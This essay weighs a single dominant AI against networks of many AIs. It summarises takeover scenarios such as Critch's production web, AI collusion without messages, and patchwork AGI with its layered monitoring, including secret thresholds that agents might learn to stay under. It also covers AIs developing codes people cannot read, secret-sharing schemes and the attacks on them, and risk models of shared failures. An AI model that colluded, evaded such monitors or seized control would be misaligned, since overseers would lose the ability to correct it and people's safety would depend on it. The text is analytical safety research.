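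Hanson also thought that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks badly wrong. His view of how AI would progress has held up better, since the leading companies' models are still close in capability in 2026. According to a later comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, computing power also turned out to matter far more than Yudkowsky had allowed for. That favours Hanson, because several companies can buy computers, whereas one company might keep an important idea to itself. But Yudkowsky only predicted a jump at "some point" in AI development, so years of steady progress beforehand don't refute him.

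A network could also collapse without any such jump. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* argues that a leader could pull decisively ahead even in a slow takeoff, contrary to the common view that trade and theft would spread each advance and coalitions would hold the leader back. One reason is that a lead measured in months becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. If AI research ran ten times as fast as it does now, a six-month lead would contain as much progress as five years do today. The narrow gaps of 2026 therefore offer little reassurance about what happens once AI does most of the research.

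Wu replies that a technical lead is not the same as power. The United States had nuclear weapons first but did not gain control of the Soviet Union. Hahn and Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. Rivals can prepare during such an interval, and they only have to resist the leader, which is usually easier than dominating everyone. This argument is good for inventions that need factories but weaker for software, which can spread to existing computers in hours. An AI could also wreck civilisation in a failed attempt to dominate it.

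Hanson later suggested that the transition would take about a decade, long enough for ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal alignment problems. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that he gets this figure by extending a trend in past economic growth, without explaining why the trend should apply to AI.

### A balance that leaves people out

Even if no AI pulls ahead, a balance of power mainly protects the powers that take part in it. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance among them partly by dividing Poland.

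The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a similar scenario with machines in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Three automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories. One expands faster than the other two, but they agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors to avoid a conflict. The agreement holds, but the factories use up or destroy the farmland, water and oxygen that people need, and humanity dies out.

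AIs may also be better than people at reaching such agreements. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that digital agents can exchange information very quickly and may be copies of a single model. They can also collude without negotiating. Economists have found that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by watching the market. Drexler's proposal to restrict communication between AIs would not prevent this kind of collusion, because the algorithms send each other no messages.

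AIs might even merge. If an AI's parts all share one goal, it can grow without the disloyalty and internal politics that make big organisations inefficient, so two owners might gain by putting all their resources under a single system. Ngo (2020), in the discussion below his essay *AGIs as collectives*, doubts this because each owner would want proof that the joint AI was aligned. If it served one person, the others would in effect be making that person a dictator. He also expects differences in intelligence to matter more than easier coordination, and thinks that aligned AIs would create so much wealth that economic competition would be weak, though military competition might not be. These are good reasons for people not to merge their AIs, but they don't apply to AIs that no longer need people's permission.

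The AIs in a network could also become misaligned by learning from one another. Akbir and Kirk compare a new AI to a child joining a class of thirty. Its makers have aligned it well and check it at the end of each day, but during the day it learns from other AIs. Suppose it meets one that produces more energy while damaging the environment. The new AI copies it because it is successful and its aims look nearly right. The other AI then copies the new AI's slightly altered behaviour. After enough rounds, both are dangerously misaligned. This can happen without any change to their trained parameters, since text in a prompt is sometimes enough to make a helpful model toxic.

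Akbir and Kirk see three kinds of remedy, all with drawbacks. People can set up impartial bodies, but usually do so after the damage is done. Developers can train AIs to be altruistic, but others may exploit them. An AI can reward and punish its neighbours to encourage cooperation, but current methods only work if it knows how its neighbours learn or what their parameters are.

Wu thinks competition among AIs would probably be safer for people than rule by one AI, but the worst case in Wu's dissertation is similar to Critch's. Once AIs are powerful enough to ignore human law, they might keep people as slaves while people are useful, and later not care if famine or disease kills them. To prevent this, people would need a way to defend themselves that doesn't depend on the AIs disagreeing with one another.

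### Competition without a villain

Critch calls a catastrophe multipolar if it happens in a world with several powerful parties and none of them is the sole cause. His main example begins with software that helps managers run companies:

1. Competing technology firms sell assistants that study a company's finances and staff and recommend decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work.
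2. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so the rest follow. Automated companies prefer to deal with each other because they negotiate faster.
3. Mining, construction, energy and manufacturing companies form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Software and robots replace the remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
4. Goods become very cheap. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and they struggle to prove harm in court because consumers are benefiting.
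5. People eventually realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers automate their work before managers do. In another, banks keep up with the companies and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and the strict ones must follow or lose importance. Every version ends the same way, which Critch attributes to what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same result no matter who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up.

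If he is right, aligning or shutting down one company's AI would change little, because another company would take its place. People would also have to reduce the pressure to compete. In his "flash war", two countries each promise to annihilate the other if their monitoring systems detect an attack, and one system malfunctions. Better detectors would reduce the risk, but people would also have to change how the countries deter each other, because the risk exists only while each side relies on threats.

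Critch chose the ending of each version, so the versions illustrate the idea but are not independent evidence for it. One reader who admires Critch's post objects in the discussion that he assumes too much efficiency, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automation. Another reader thinks the biggest dangers still come from AIs with goals of their own, and that the post distracts from them.

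It is also unclear why the companies would let their owners suffocate. An AI that really served its shareholders would presumably try to secure oxygen, or at least warn them. For the story to work, the AIs must be somewhat misaligned from the start, or the owners must have stopped supervising them to keep up with competitors. The second possibility is quite believable, because a board that insisted on discussing every important decision could lose to one that didn't, even if both would have preferred to go more slowly.

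### Economy, culture and state

*Gradual Disempowerment* extends this argument from companies to society as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because institutions can't function without human work and thought. AI could remove the need for human work and thought, which is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

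Pay for labour has made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People therefore shape what the economy produces by earning and spending. Once AI can do their jobs better, companies that keep people in charge become less competitive. Employers also have to pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, but have few equivalent obligations for AI. Expectations alone can start the replacement of workers, because people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which leaves employers with fewer alternatives to AI. At worst, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some of them can't afford necessities.

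Ideas have so far needed people to spread them, which limits the harm they can do. A community that adopts a sufficiently destructive ideology tends to fail, and the ideology disappears with it. If AIs can create ideas and pass them on to other AIs, that limit no longer applies. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it may have been an early example of a cultural pattern that spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

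States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens tend to be less responsive to them, and the same might happen to a government that lived on taxes from AI companies. An obedient automated army or police force would never refuse an order. Better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they began. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and explain them.

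Kulveit and colleagues argue that these three systems may not correct each other. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. They say this would relieve poverty but make people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. They conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises this account for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People respond to what they believe is coming, sometimes so strongly that they change the outcome, as when a rumour causes a run on a sound bank. They form movements, and governments respond. The history of military technology also suggests that people decide whether to use what an invention makes possible. A society that slid towards disaster without serious opposition would be very unusual.

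This is a strong objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. But opponents of earlier technologies could strike, withhold taxes or refuse to fight, and *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that AI will weaken these kinds of pressure. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, since resistance would have to come while people still had something to withhold. According to the critique, resistance is also unlikely to go smoothly, and the most serious disruption may come from social conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist.

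### When the network becomes the superintelligence

Tomašev and his co-authors at Google DeepMind think the first powerful AI may arise through a network, whereas the arguments so far treat a network as an alternative to a single powerful AI. In their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, agents that individually fall short of general intelligence combine their skills until the group can do everything that people routinely do, and a patchwork superintelligence could follow.

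The paper illustrates the mechanism with a financial report. Agent A takes the assignment and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

Networks like this make commercial sense because a cheap specialist model is often good enough, so customers don't want to pay for the most powerful model every time. Common communication standards help agents find each other and exchange work. The network's abilities might grow slowly as agents join, or jump when someone introduces a better coordinating program, even if no individual model has improved. People could also be part of the network, doing narrow tasks for a system that sets its own goals.

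This might happen without anyone noticing. A laboratory can test a single model before release, but in a network every agent could pass its test while the group became dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems no member can solve, across a wide range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information. Even so, there may be no clear moment when the change happens. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, similarly worries that AI services from different companies might organise themselves into an opaque "megasystem". She thinks it is hard to tell whether such a "global brain" already exists, because it could have hidden abilities.

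Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence:

1. Market design. Agents trade in a partly closed market with monitored connections to the outside world. Each has an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner, and puts up a deposit before doing high-stakes work, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds wrongdoing. Fees discourage agents from harming others, for example by filling a shared database with repetitive text. Automatic circuit breakers slow or stop activity that grows too fast.
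2. Agent safety. Every agent must meet minimum standards before it enters. It has to be aligned, resist manipulation and stop when an authorised overseer tells it to, along with any tasks it has passed on to other agents.
3. Monitoring. Independent overseers look for dangerous clusters and sudden gains in ability. They keep some of their warning thresholds secret, because agents could learn to stay just below a known limit. Testers attack the market to find its weaknesses, and investigators trace failures back through the logs.
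4. Regulation. The law makes someone liable for what a group of agents does, much as it holds a company responsible for its employees' work. Insurers charge more for riskier agents. Governments limit how much computing power any group can accumulate, and coordinate their rules so that no country becomes a safe haven.

The paper argues that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can watch what passes between agents more easily than what happens inside an agent. This is an advantage if people can understand the messages. Akbir and Kirk warn that people may not be able to, since AIs that learn to communicate with one another usually develop codes that people can't interpret.

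There are other difficulties, several of which Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the measures still need development. Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so unsafe ones may win customers. A highly capable system could overwhelm the people who are supposed to approve its actions. The layers reinforce each other only if they tend to fail for different reasons, which is unlikely if they all rely on one model. Someone also has to run the registry and the circuit breakers, and whoever took control of them, whether a person or the patchwork AGI itself, could disable the safeguards or turn them against everyone else.

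### Access, misuse and liberty

Naam favours wide access because it makes a monopoly harder to sustain. In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) shares Naam's concern about concentrated power but doubts that wide access would prevent it. Dickens argues that people have rights today partly because power is spread fairly evenly, so the most powerful person in the world has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) could change this, and people would then have civil liberties only if those who controlled it allowed them.

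Giving everyone a superintelligence may not solve the problem, because whoever built it first would have to give it away voluntarily. Wide access would also put it in the hands of people who want to cause harm, and if attacking is easier than defending, a few of them could do catastrophic damage. Naam would reply that defenders get better tools too. That helps when defenders can fix a weakness as fast as attackers can exploit it, but they may not be able to do so against every kind of weapon.

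Dickens sketches a gradual plan that might avoid the first difficulty. Everyone receives an AI assistant that is clever but not superintelligent. Developers then make a small improvement, give everyone the new version, and repeat. Each step has to be small enough that the new AI could not defeat all the old ones together, so a developer who kept the new version for itself could not use it to overpower everyone else. Dickens gives this a 1–10% chance of working, even assuming that the older AIs would fight on the same side, and doubts that it would help with misuse.

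The plan would still need a binding international agreement to keep progress slow, forbid AIs from repeatedly improving themselves, monitor computer chips and shut down the data centres of anyone who cheated. Dickens therefore prefers a treaty that pauses all AI development, which he thinks would be no harder and less risky. A complete pause might be harder to agree on, since governments would have to give up more, but inspectors could enforce it more easily than a rule that allowed small improvements and banned large ones.

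Dickens also worries about conflict among many superintelligent AIs. They might wage war, take revenge, or threaten torture to get their way and then carry out the threat. A single AI would have no rivals to fight. Even a network that preserved human liberty might do nothing for other beings that can suffer, such as factory-farmed chickens, which won't have superintelligent assistants of their own. This is a limitation of the network but not an argument for a single AI, which would help animals only if it cared about them.

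### The case for a singleton

Many of these dangers arise because anyone who acts alone would be at a disadvantage. The boards in Critch's story might all like to automate more slowly, and both countries might like to stop threatening each other, but only if the others did the same. The main positive argument for a singleton is that it could make and enforce such agreements. It could end arms races between states, stop developers from racing each other to build AI, and prevent companies from evading safety rules by moving abroad.

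Bostrom also worried that, in the long run, competing agents that devote everything to survival and growth may gradually displace those that spend something on art, friendship or happiness, even if nobody wants this. A singleton could change the incentives so that agents no longer gained by giving up what people value. His vulnerable world hypothesis, that some future invention might make mass destruction easy, adds another reason for worldwide policing.

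The long-term argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI that cared about people could save and invest as much as its rivals at first and spend more on people later. In a vastly richer economy, keeping everyone alive and comfortable would cost only a tiny share of output. But during a fast and evenly matched race, even a small cost might decide who survived, so some protection would still be needed early on.

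The argument about enforcement is stronger, but it doesn't show that one AI should rule. People could give an international body the power to inspect data centres without giving it control over speech or taxes. Tomašev and colleagues mention another possibility, in which governments set safety goals and license private auditors and insurers, who compete to check compliance. Auditors who depend on clients for income may be too lenient, so somebody would have to supervise them too.

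A singleton with much wider powers would be hard to correct, and elections would not necessarily make it safe. Dickens distinguishes giving many people their own AIs from letting a majority control a single AI, which could force everyone else to live as the majority wished. The case for enforcing a few common rules is therefore considerably stronger than the case for putting one decision-maker in charge of everything.

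### What governing the network would change

Common rules would help most with the dangers of competition. Critch's production web and flash war are arguments against an ungoverned network, and he thinks better ways of cooperating could prevent both. The patchwork AGI hypothesis is also mainly an argument for governing networks, which is why its authors propose four layers of defence. Dickens's objections about misuse are harder to answer with rules, especially once people have downloaded a dangerous model, but a government could still restrict access before release.

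*Gradual Disempowerment* raises a problem for governed networks too, because a state that no longer needed its citizens might stop enforcing the rules that protected them. The danger that AIs will bargain with each other also remains if people rely on those AIs to police each other. In both cases, governing the network protects people only while they keep enough power to hold its governors to account.

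The argument from a decisive strategic advantage applies to every network. Rules can't restrain an AI that can defeat everyone who might enforce them, so a governed network would have to stop any member from getting that far ahead.

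## Seven conditions that decide which arrangement is safer

Whether a network could stop one member from getting too far ahead depends on things nobody knows yet, such as how fast AI will improve itself and how easily someone could steal a copy. In 2015 Ben Goertzel offered little more than a guess that many AIs would be safer than one. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (June 2026), he argues more carefully that neither openness nor central control is safe in itself, and that which is safer depends on seven conditions he calls hinges.

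Goertzel was replying to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from earlier that month, argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI work, with a way for developers to verify that the others had stopped too. OpenAI's policy blueprint, as Goertzel describes it, wanted the United States to keep its lead and defences to improve faster than attacks. He thinks each company found one part of the solution and mistook it for the whole. An arrangement meets his own, deliberately low standard if AI doesn't kill, enslave or torment people, even if its values end up very unlike theirs.

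Goertzel has a stake in the conclusion. He leads SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance, which are building an AI framework called Hyperon and a blockchain called ASI:Chain that would let Hyperon run on many people's machines without a central owner. In an interview, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira puts the market value of the alliance's digital token at $541 million. Goertzel also told Shapira that he would speed up all AI research equally if he could, because he expects to reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government do. Many of the racers he criticises could give the same reason. His list is still useful because readers can apply it and reach different answers.

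| Condition | Central control looks safer if | A network looks safer if |
|---|---|---|
| Computing centres | Advanced AI needs huge, expensive machines that governments can find and watch | It runs on ordinary, scattered machines, so nobody can enforce central control |
| Observability | Inspectors can see into a few laboratories but not into thousands of separate systems | Anyone can examine the network, while laboratories stay sealed |
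| Takeoff | Progress comes in a sudden leap, and a careful developer makes it first | Progress is gradual enough for others to keep up |
| Forking | One person can copy the AI and run it alone for any purpose | The AI works well only as part of the shared network |
| Lead over copies | A small breakaway group can catch up cheaply | The whole network improves faster than any copy |
| Offence and defence | Attacks are quick, hard to trace and impossible to undo | Defenders can spot attacks and repair the damage in time |
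| Governance | The few people in charge mean well, understand the technology and answer to the public | The participants represent people better than a company or state would, and can act competently |

Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing another. For example, excellent governance offers little protection if anyone can steal a copy of the AI.

### Computing centres, visibility and speed

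Goertzel starts with computing centres because, if advanced AI can run anywhere, the only choice left is what kind of network to build. He says Hyperon doesn't need giant centres. The neural networks that suit it best learn by predictive coding, in which each part adjusts mostly in response to its neighbours. Today's leading models use backpropagation, which passes corrections back through the entire model and works best on tightly connected machines. He argues that if Hyperon succeeds, governments will have no large installation to monitor and no way to enforce a pause.

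A defender of central control would reply that Hyperon hasn't succeeded yet. The leading models still come out of large data centres, and monitoring might work while that remains true. But Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think it would take much stricter auditing than a company's basic accounts of its computing. Goertzel's argument is also somewhat circular, since his own project would help make central control impossible. Anyone who wanted to keep the option of a pause could take that as a reason to stop Hyperon.

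Goertzel's case on observability is better. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's leading models, is nearly a black box, so people mostly infer its aims from its behaviour. Hyperon uses explicit logic as well as neural networks, and people can read its chains of inference, search its store of knowledge and inspect the small programs it evolves to solve problems. Goertzel also argues that strong security doesn't make a closed laboratory safe for everyone when people can't see what is happening inside.

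But whether an AI's reasoning is readable depends on its software, not its owner, and a government laboratory could run Hyperon too. Closed companies can also let outsiders in. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to give independent evaluators about as much access as the company's own risk assessors have. But access may not be enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure even in public models. Goertzel's own systems aren't fully readable either. He told Shapira that his OmegaClaw agents still depend on standard language models, which he criticizes as black boxes, for much of what they can do.

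Goertzel writes in the essay that nobody knows how fast takeoff will be, but that small, readable improvements are safer at any speed. In the interview, however, he predicted human-level AGI in about 2029 and a massive jump within six to twelve months of it. He reasoned that such a system could make itself ten to a hundred times more efficient just by rewriting its software, and that the jump might take longer than a week only because a sensible AGI would be careful about altering itself. An AI may fully train its successor even sooner. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark sees a better than 60% chance of this by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

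A defender of central control would say that readable improvements help only if people can read them as fast as they arrive and stop the ones they don't like. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company. A company can at least order its staff to wait, whereas the members of a network without an owner would have to agree to wait. Amodei (2026) concludes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down now so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Goertzel could answer that a sudden leap inside one company would give it a decisive strategic advantage. A fast takeoff would therefore make either arrangement less safe.

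### Copies that get away

Forking is usually healthy in open-source software. If a program's maintainers neglect it, others can copy the code and improve it, and Goertzel says he is generally happy when people do that with his. Forking becomes a safety problem once the copy has dangerous abilities, because whoever takes it can retrain it to replace its beneficial goals with their own. The rest of the network then has no say in what the copy does.

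Open-weight models are easy to fork, and Goertzel thinks an uncoordinated swarm of them would be dangerous. Anyone who forked his network would get the code but lose the other agents, the constantly updated shared knowledge, and the records of who can be trusted. He calls this a soft moat. This protection may be weak, since *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes the Hyperon framework, states that it can run perfectly well without the blockchain tools. Goertzel also concedes that a determined state might rebuild enough of the network's advantages outside it.

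A centrally controlled project can guard against forking more simply, by keeping the model on guarded computers. Goertzel replies that a lead based on secrecy disappears once spies or imitators catch up. He argues that a network's lead should grow as more people join, because each participant adds knowledge that improves the whole, so a copy would have to catch up with a network that keeps improving. This is plausible, but he gives no measurements to support it. A breakaway group could also keep an ordinary account on the network, continue reading its published research, and add what it learned to its private copy.

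### A secret that no machine holds

Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* proposes making forking harder by letting the network's most dangerous ability exist only while many machines compute together. The method relies on secret sharing, which splits information into shares that are useless until enough of them are combined.

Suppose three machines have to guard the number 7, so that any two can recover it but one alone can't. Take a line that starts at 7 and climbs by 3 at each step, y = 7 + 3x, and give each machine one point on it. Machine 1 gets 10, machine 2 gets 13 and machine 3 gets 16. The points from machines 1 and 3 show that the line climbs by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so it must start at 7. Machine 1's point isn't enough by itself, because a line through one point could start anywhere. Real systems choose the slope at random and use arithmetic that wraps round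 at a prime number, so that one machine's point gives no clue to the secret number.

The machines can also calculate with numbers that none of them holds. Suppose they share a second secret, 5, using the line y = 5 + 4x, and each machine adds its two shares together.

| Machine | Share of 7 | Share of 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 2 | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| 3 | 16 | 17 | 33 |

The sums lie on a line that starts at 12, so any two machines can find the total by comparing their sums, without revealing their shares of 7 and 5. The machines can also multiply, but they have to exchange more messages to do it, which makes long calculations slow. Cryptographers call this kind of joint calculation secure multiparty computation.

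Goertzel would use it to protect Hyperon's inference controller, which chooses the next step of reasoning from a vast number of options. He considers this the hardest part of making logical AI work at scale. The controller has to learn from experience which steps tend to succeed. He expects lessons from biology, finance and other fields to combine into general rules that couldn't be learned from any single field, so someone who stole only the biology part wouldn't get those rules.

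A thief could still copy the finished controller if it were stored whole. Goertzel would therefore keep it only as shares on many machines and never put them together. When the system needed a decision, enough of the machines would compute it jointly and release only the next step, such as requesting a piece of evidence, merging two conclusions or refusing the task.

Ordinary reasoning would stay outside this protected layer, because encryption requires a lot of computation. Higher-stakes questions would require more machines, and more kinds of them. A trivial question might need no special approval, while one that combined biology, chemistry and security might need trusted machines from each field, independent validators and a governing group's consent.

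Goertzel argues that this protection needn't make the AI much less capable. Many methods perform almost as well as the best one, he says, so designers can choose whichever of these is hardest to steal. This works only if at least one of them is hard to steal, which nobody has shown. Goertzel says he has only begun to work out the mathematics and his team is still debugging the infrastructure. He reports no test of the protected controller and no figure for how much the encryption would slow it down.

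The proposal also conflicts with Goertzel's case for observability, because the controller is the part of the system that most needs inspection and it would be the hardest to inspect. Nobody can read the controller if nobody ever assembles it. Goertzel would keep records of who authorised each decision and use cryptographic proofs that reveal selected facts. These might show that the machines had followed the rules, but they wouldn't let an ordinary member see what the controller had learned.

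Central controllers could use similar cryptography. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a proposal by Trask to encrypt an AI so that its answers are also encrypted, and a person with the secret key decides when to read them. That puts a lot of trust in one person, but several governments could each hold a share of the key so that none of them could use the AI alone. Secret sharing by itself is therefore not an argument for an open network.

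### Ways round the secret

Even if the cryptography works, an attacker can imitate the controller by asking the network many questions, recording what it does, and training another model to behave the same way. Goertzel calls this the real remaining attack. He would limit how much each answer reveals and how many questions a user can ask, watch for suspicious patterns, and make the controller depend on live information that keeps changing. A closed company can also limit and monitor its customers' questions, so the network has no obvious advantage against this attack.

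Secret sharing also can't stop misuse by people who have permission. If the required machines approve a harmful request, the network will carry it out unless another safeguard blocks it. Goertzel would add task screening, refusal rules and human review, which are much the same safeguards a central laboratory would need.

Faked identities are a particular danger for an open network. If a decision needs 60 of 100 machines, someone who secretly runs 60 can make it alone, even if the machines look independent. Goertzel's scheme therefore needs a reliable way to tell who runs each machine and how far to trust them. Software faults could do just as much damage, and he warns that a single error log containing the reassembled controller could ruin the scheme. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that securing AI requires control of the environment it runs in. That control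 is hard to achieve on strangers' computers and much easier in a guarded data centre.

Finally, the protection is weak at first, because the controller becomes hard to reproduce only after the network has gathered a large store of protected experience and its members have built up reputations. Goertzel told Shapira that the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence worries him most, because people will be trying to use AGI for their own ends. If that period lasts only six to twelve months, the network will need to have built its defences beforehand, perhaps by protecting less capable systems first. If it built them only after reaching AGI, it would be easiest to copy during roughly the period that worries Goertzel most.

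### When one copy is enough

The balance between offence and defence depends on how quickly an attack causes harm, whether anyone can see it coming or trace it, how far it spreads, and whether a remedy exists. Goertzel expects a network to do well against attacks on software because thousands of people can look for weaknesses, check where a program came from and distribute a fix. He doubts that OpenAI could achieve the same by training its models to favour defence, because anyone who holds the weights can train that preference out, and the customer who deploys a model, which might be a military that wants to attack, decides what to use it for.

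Goertzel's most serious concession concerns engineered pathogens. No one can recall a virus that is already spreading, whereas a hacked computer can often be repaired. He imagines a group with a copy only a tenth as intelligent as the global network. The group designs a disease that kills most of humanity, waits in a bunker for a month and comes out to take over. It needs only a brief advantage in one field, while the defenders have to detect and contain attacks in every field.

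Let C be the capability of the whole network, F the most capability that an attacker with a given budget and amount of time could steal or rebuild, and D the level at which a separate system could cause a catastrophe. Goertzel wants the secret-sharing design to keep F below D while C is far above it. He gives no values, but suppose that C is 100, D is 10 and an attacker can capture 2% of the network's capability. F is then 2, which is below D. If C grows to 1,000 and the attacker can still capture 2%, F rises to 20, and the attacker's copy could cause a catastrophe even though the network is still fifty times as capable.

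Even if the network stays ahead, the proportion that an attacker can capture therefore has to fall as the network improves, unless defences improve enough to raise D too. For pathogens, D may rise slowly because laboratories still have to test vaccines and people still have to receive them.

A defender of central control would say this is why dangerous models should stay in as few hands as possible. Goertzel answers that secrecy won't give robust protection either, since other people will steal the methods or find cheaper ones. He allows for exceptions if AGI permanently requires enormous computing centres or if a worldwide surveillance state enforces the secrecy. But even temporary central control can be useful. A year's delay could matter a great deal if governments spent it preparing for engineered diseases, and a fork could eliminate that delay. On this condition the defender has the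 better argument, at least for abilities that could produce a pathogen.

### Who would be in charge

Goertzel argues that a company works for its shareholders and a state for its own dominance, so both will treat human welfare as a constraint. A network would pursue a mixture of what its participants want, which he thinks is closer to the general good. But people with no tokens, no computer and no technical knowledge could have very little influence over it, and they include many of those in poor countries whom Goertzel fears AI will leave without work or support.

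Those who do take part won't necessarily have an equal say. In an interview with DL News, Goertzel named delegated proof of stake as one of the democratic mechanisms planned for ASI:Chain. In such systems, people who hold more tokens generally get more votes in choosing the delegates who run the chain. Goertzel admits that large holders can take control of this kind of system. He wants to give weight to reputation as well as wealth and to set constitutional limits on what a majority can do, but says his team hasn't solved the problem.

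Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. A defender of central control could add that a few known companies are easier to regulate than many anonymous machine owners, and that voters can replace an elected government. These points support public control more than control by the companies. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questions whether the industry should police itself.

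Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, rejects the search for the right people to control AI, because everyone, himself included, has both good and bad motives. That is a sound reason to want institutions that can survive bad leaders, and it applies equally to the people who would govern ASI:Chain. They would also need to be competent, and a network that has to consult many members may respond too slowly in an emergency.

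Preventing forks would make this problem worse. The freedom to leave with a working copy is dangerous, but it also restrains whoever runs the network, much as emigration can restrain a bad government. If Goertzel's design worked perfectly, members who stopped trusting the governors could take the public code with them but not the intelligence they had helped to build. They would have to regain control from inside, under rules the governors might already have changed.

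## What mathematical models show

Goertzel lists the conditions that matter, but not how much each one matters. Mathematical models can help because their builders must state every assumption, and anyone else can change an assumption and recalculate. A model can show whether a conclusion follows from its premises and which premise affects the conclusion most. No model can predict the actual risk from AI, since nobody knows the right numbers to put in.

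### Ten AIs and a shared flaw

Suppose the world has ten AIs instead of one, and each has a 5% chance of being catastrophically misaligned. If any one of them can cause a catastrophe, people are safe only if none is misaligned. The chance of that is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the risk is about 40%. If the others can overpower any group smaller than six, a catastrophe requires at least six misaligned AIs, and the risk is only about 3 in a million.

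Both figures assume that the AIs fail independently, like ten separate throws of a die. If 4 of the 5 percentage points instead came from a flaw that all ten share, such as a mistake in a training method that every developer uses, each AI by itself would be as dangerous as before, but the totals would change.

| | Failures are independent | 4 of the 5 points come from a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
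| Any one AI can cause the catastrophe | About 40% | About 13.5% |
| At least six must fail together | About 3 in a million | About 4% |

The right-hand column assumes a 4% chance that the shared flaw makes all ten AIs fail at once. Otherwise, each AI has roughly a 1% chance of failing independently. The shared flaw lowers the risk when one failure is enough, because more of the failures happen together rather than on separate occasions. When six must fail, it raises the risk more than 14,000 times, to about 4%, compared with 5% for a single AI.

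Ten AIs are therefore much safer than one only if no single system can cause the catastrophe and the systems don't share their failures. The second condition is very strict. If the shared flaw contributed just a tenth of a percentage point to each AI's risk of failure, the risk of six or more failing together would still be about 1 in 1,000, over 300 times the figure for independent failures. Adding another hundred AIs with the same flaw would not reduce that risk, which is why engineers worry so much about common-cause failure.

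Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, do a similar calculation for the safeguards on one AI. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail at once one time in ten billion if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they share every weakness. Dung and Mai then check seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively conclude that many of the conditions would defeat several techniques. For example, some techniques may work only up to a certain level of AI ability, so a sudden jump in ability could defeat them all. Several could also fail if developers refuse to accept the "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance of a safe system.

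These conditions could affect separate companies as well as separate safeguards. Most leading developers use some version of training on human ratings, and commercial pressure that makes one cut costs is likely to affect its competitors too. But the figure of 4 points is invented, and only experiments can show how often real models make errors at the same time.

### When the others have to stop a deviant AI

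The table treats all ten AIs as equally strong, but five weak systems may be unable to stop one strong one. The blog post *“Redundant” AI alignment* accounts for such differences in strength. In its scenario, someone has built a superhuman AI, found a way to align it, and made many instances to look after different people. Each instance has a random capability and some probability of turning against humanity. If one does, the others can shut it down only if their capability exceeds its own.

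The result depends on how the others' capabilities combine. If they can't work together, only the most capable of them counts. The most capable AI is then the only one that can escape, so the risk is the chance that this AI turns. If that chance is 5% for every AI, adding more AIs doesn't change the risk. If more capable AIs are more likely to turn, adding more increases the risk, because the strongest member of a large group tends to be stronger than that of a small one.

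If the other AIs instead cooperate perfectly against the strongest, their capabilities add together. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. A second AI still doesn't reduce the risk, because the stronger of two can always defeat the weaker. A third AI cuts the risk to a half of its original level, a fourth to a sixth, and a fifth to a twenty-fourth.

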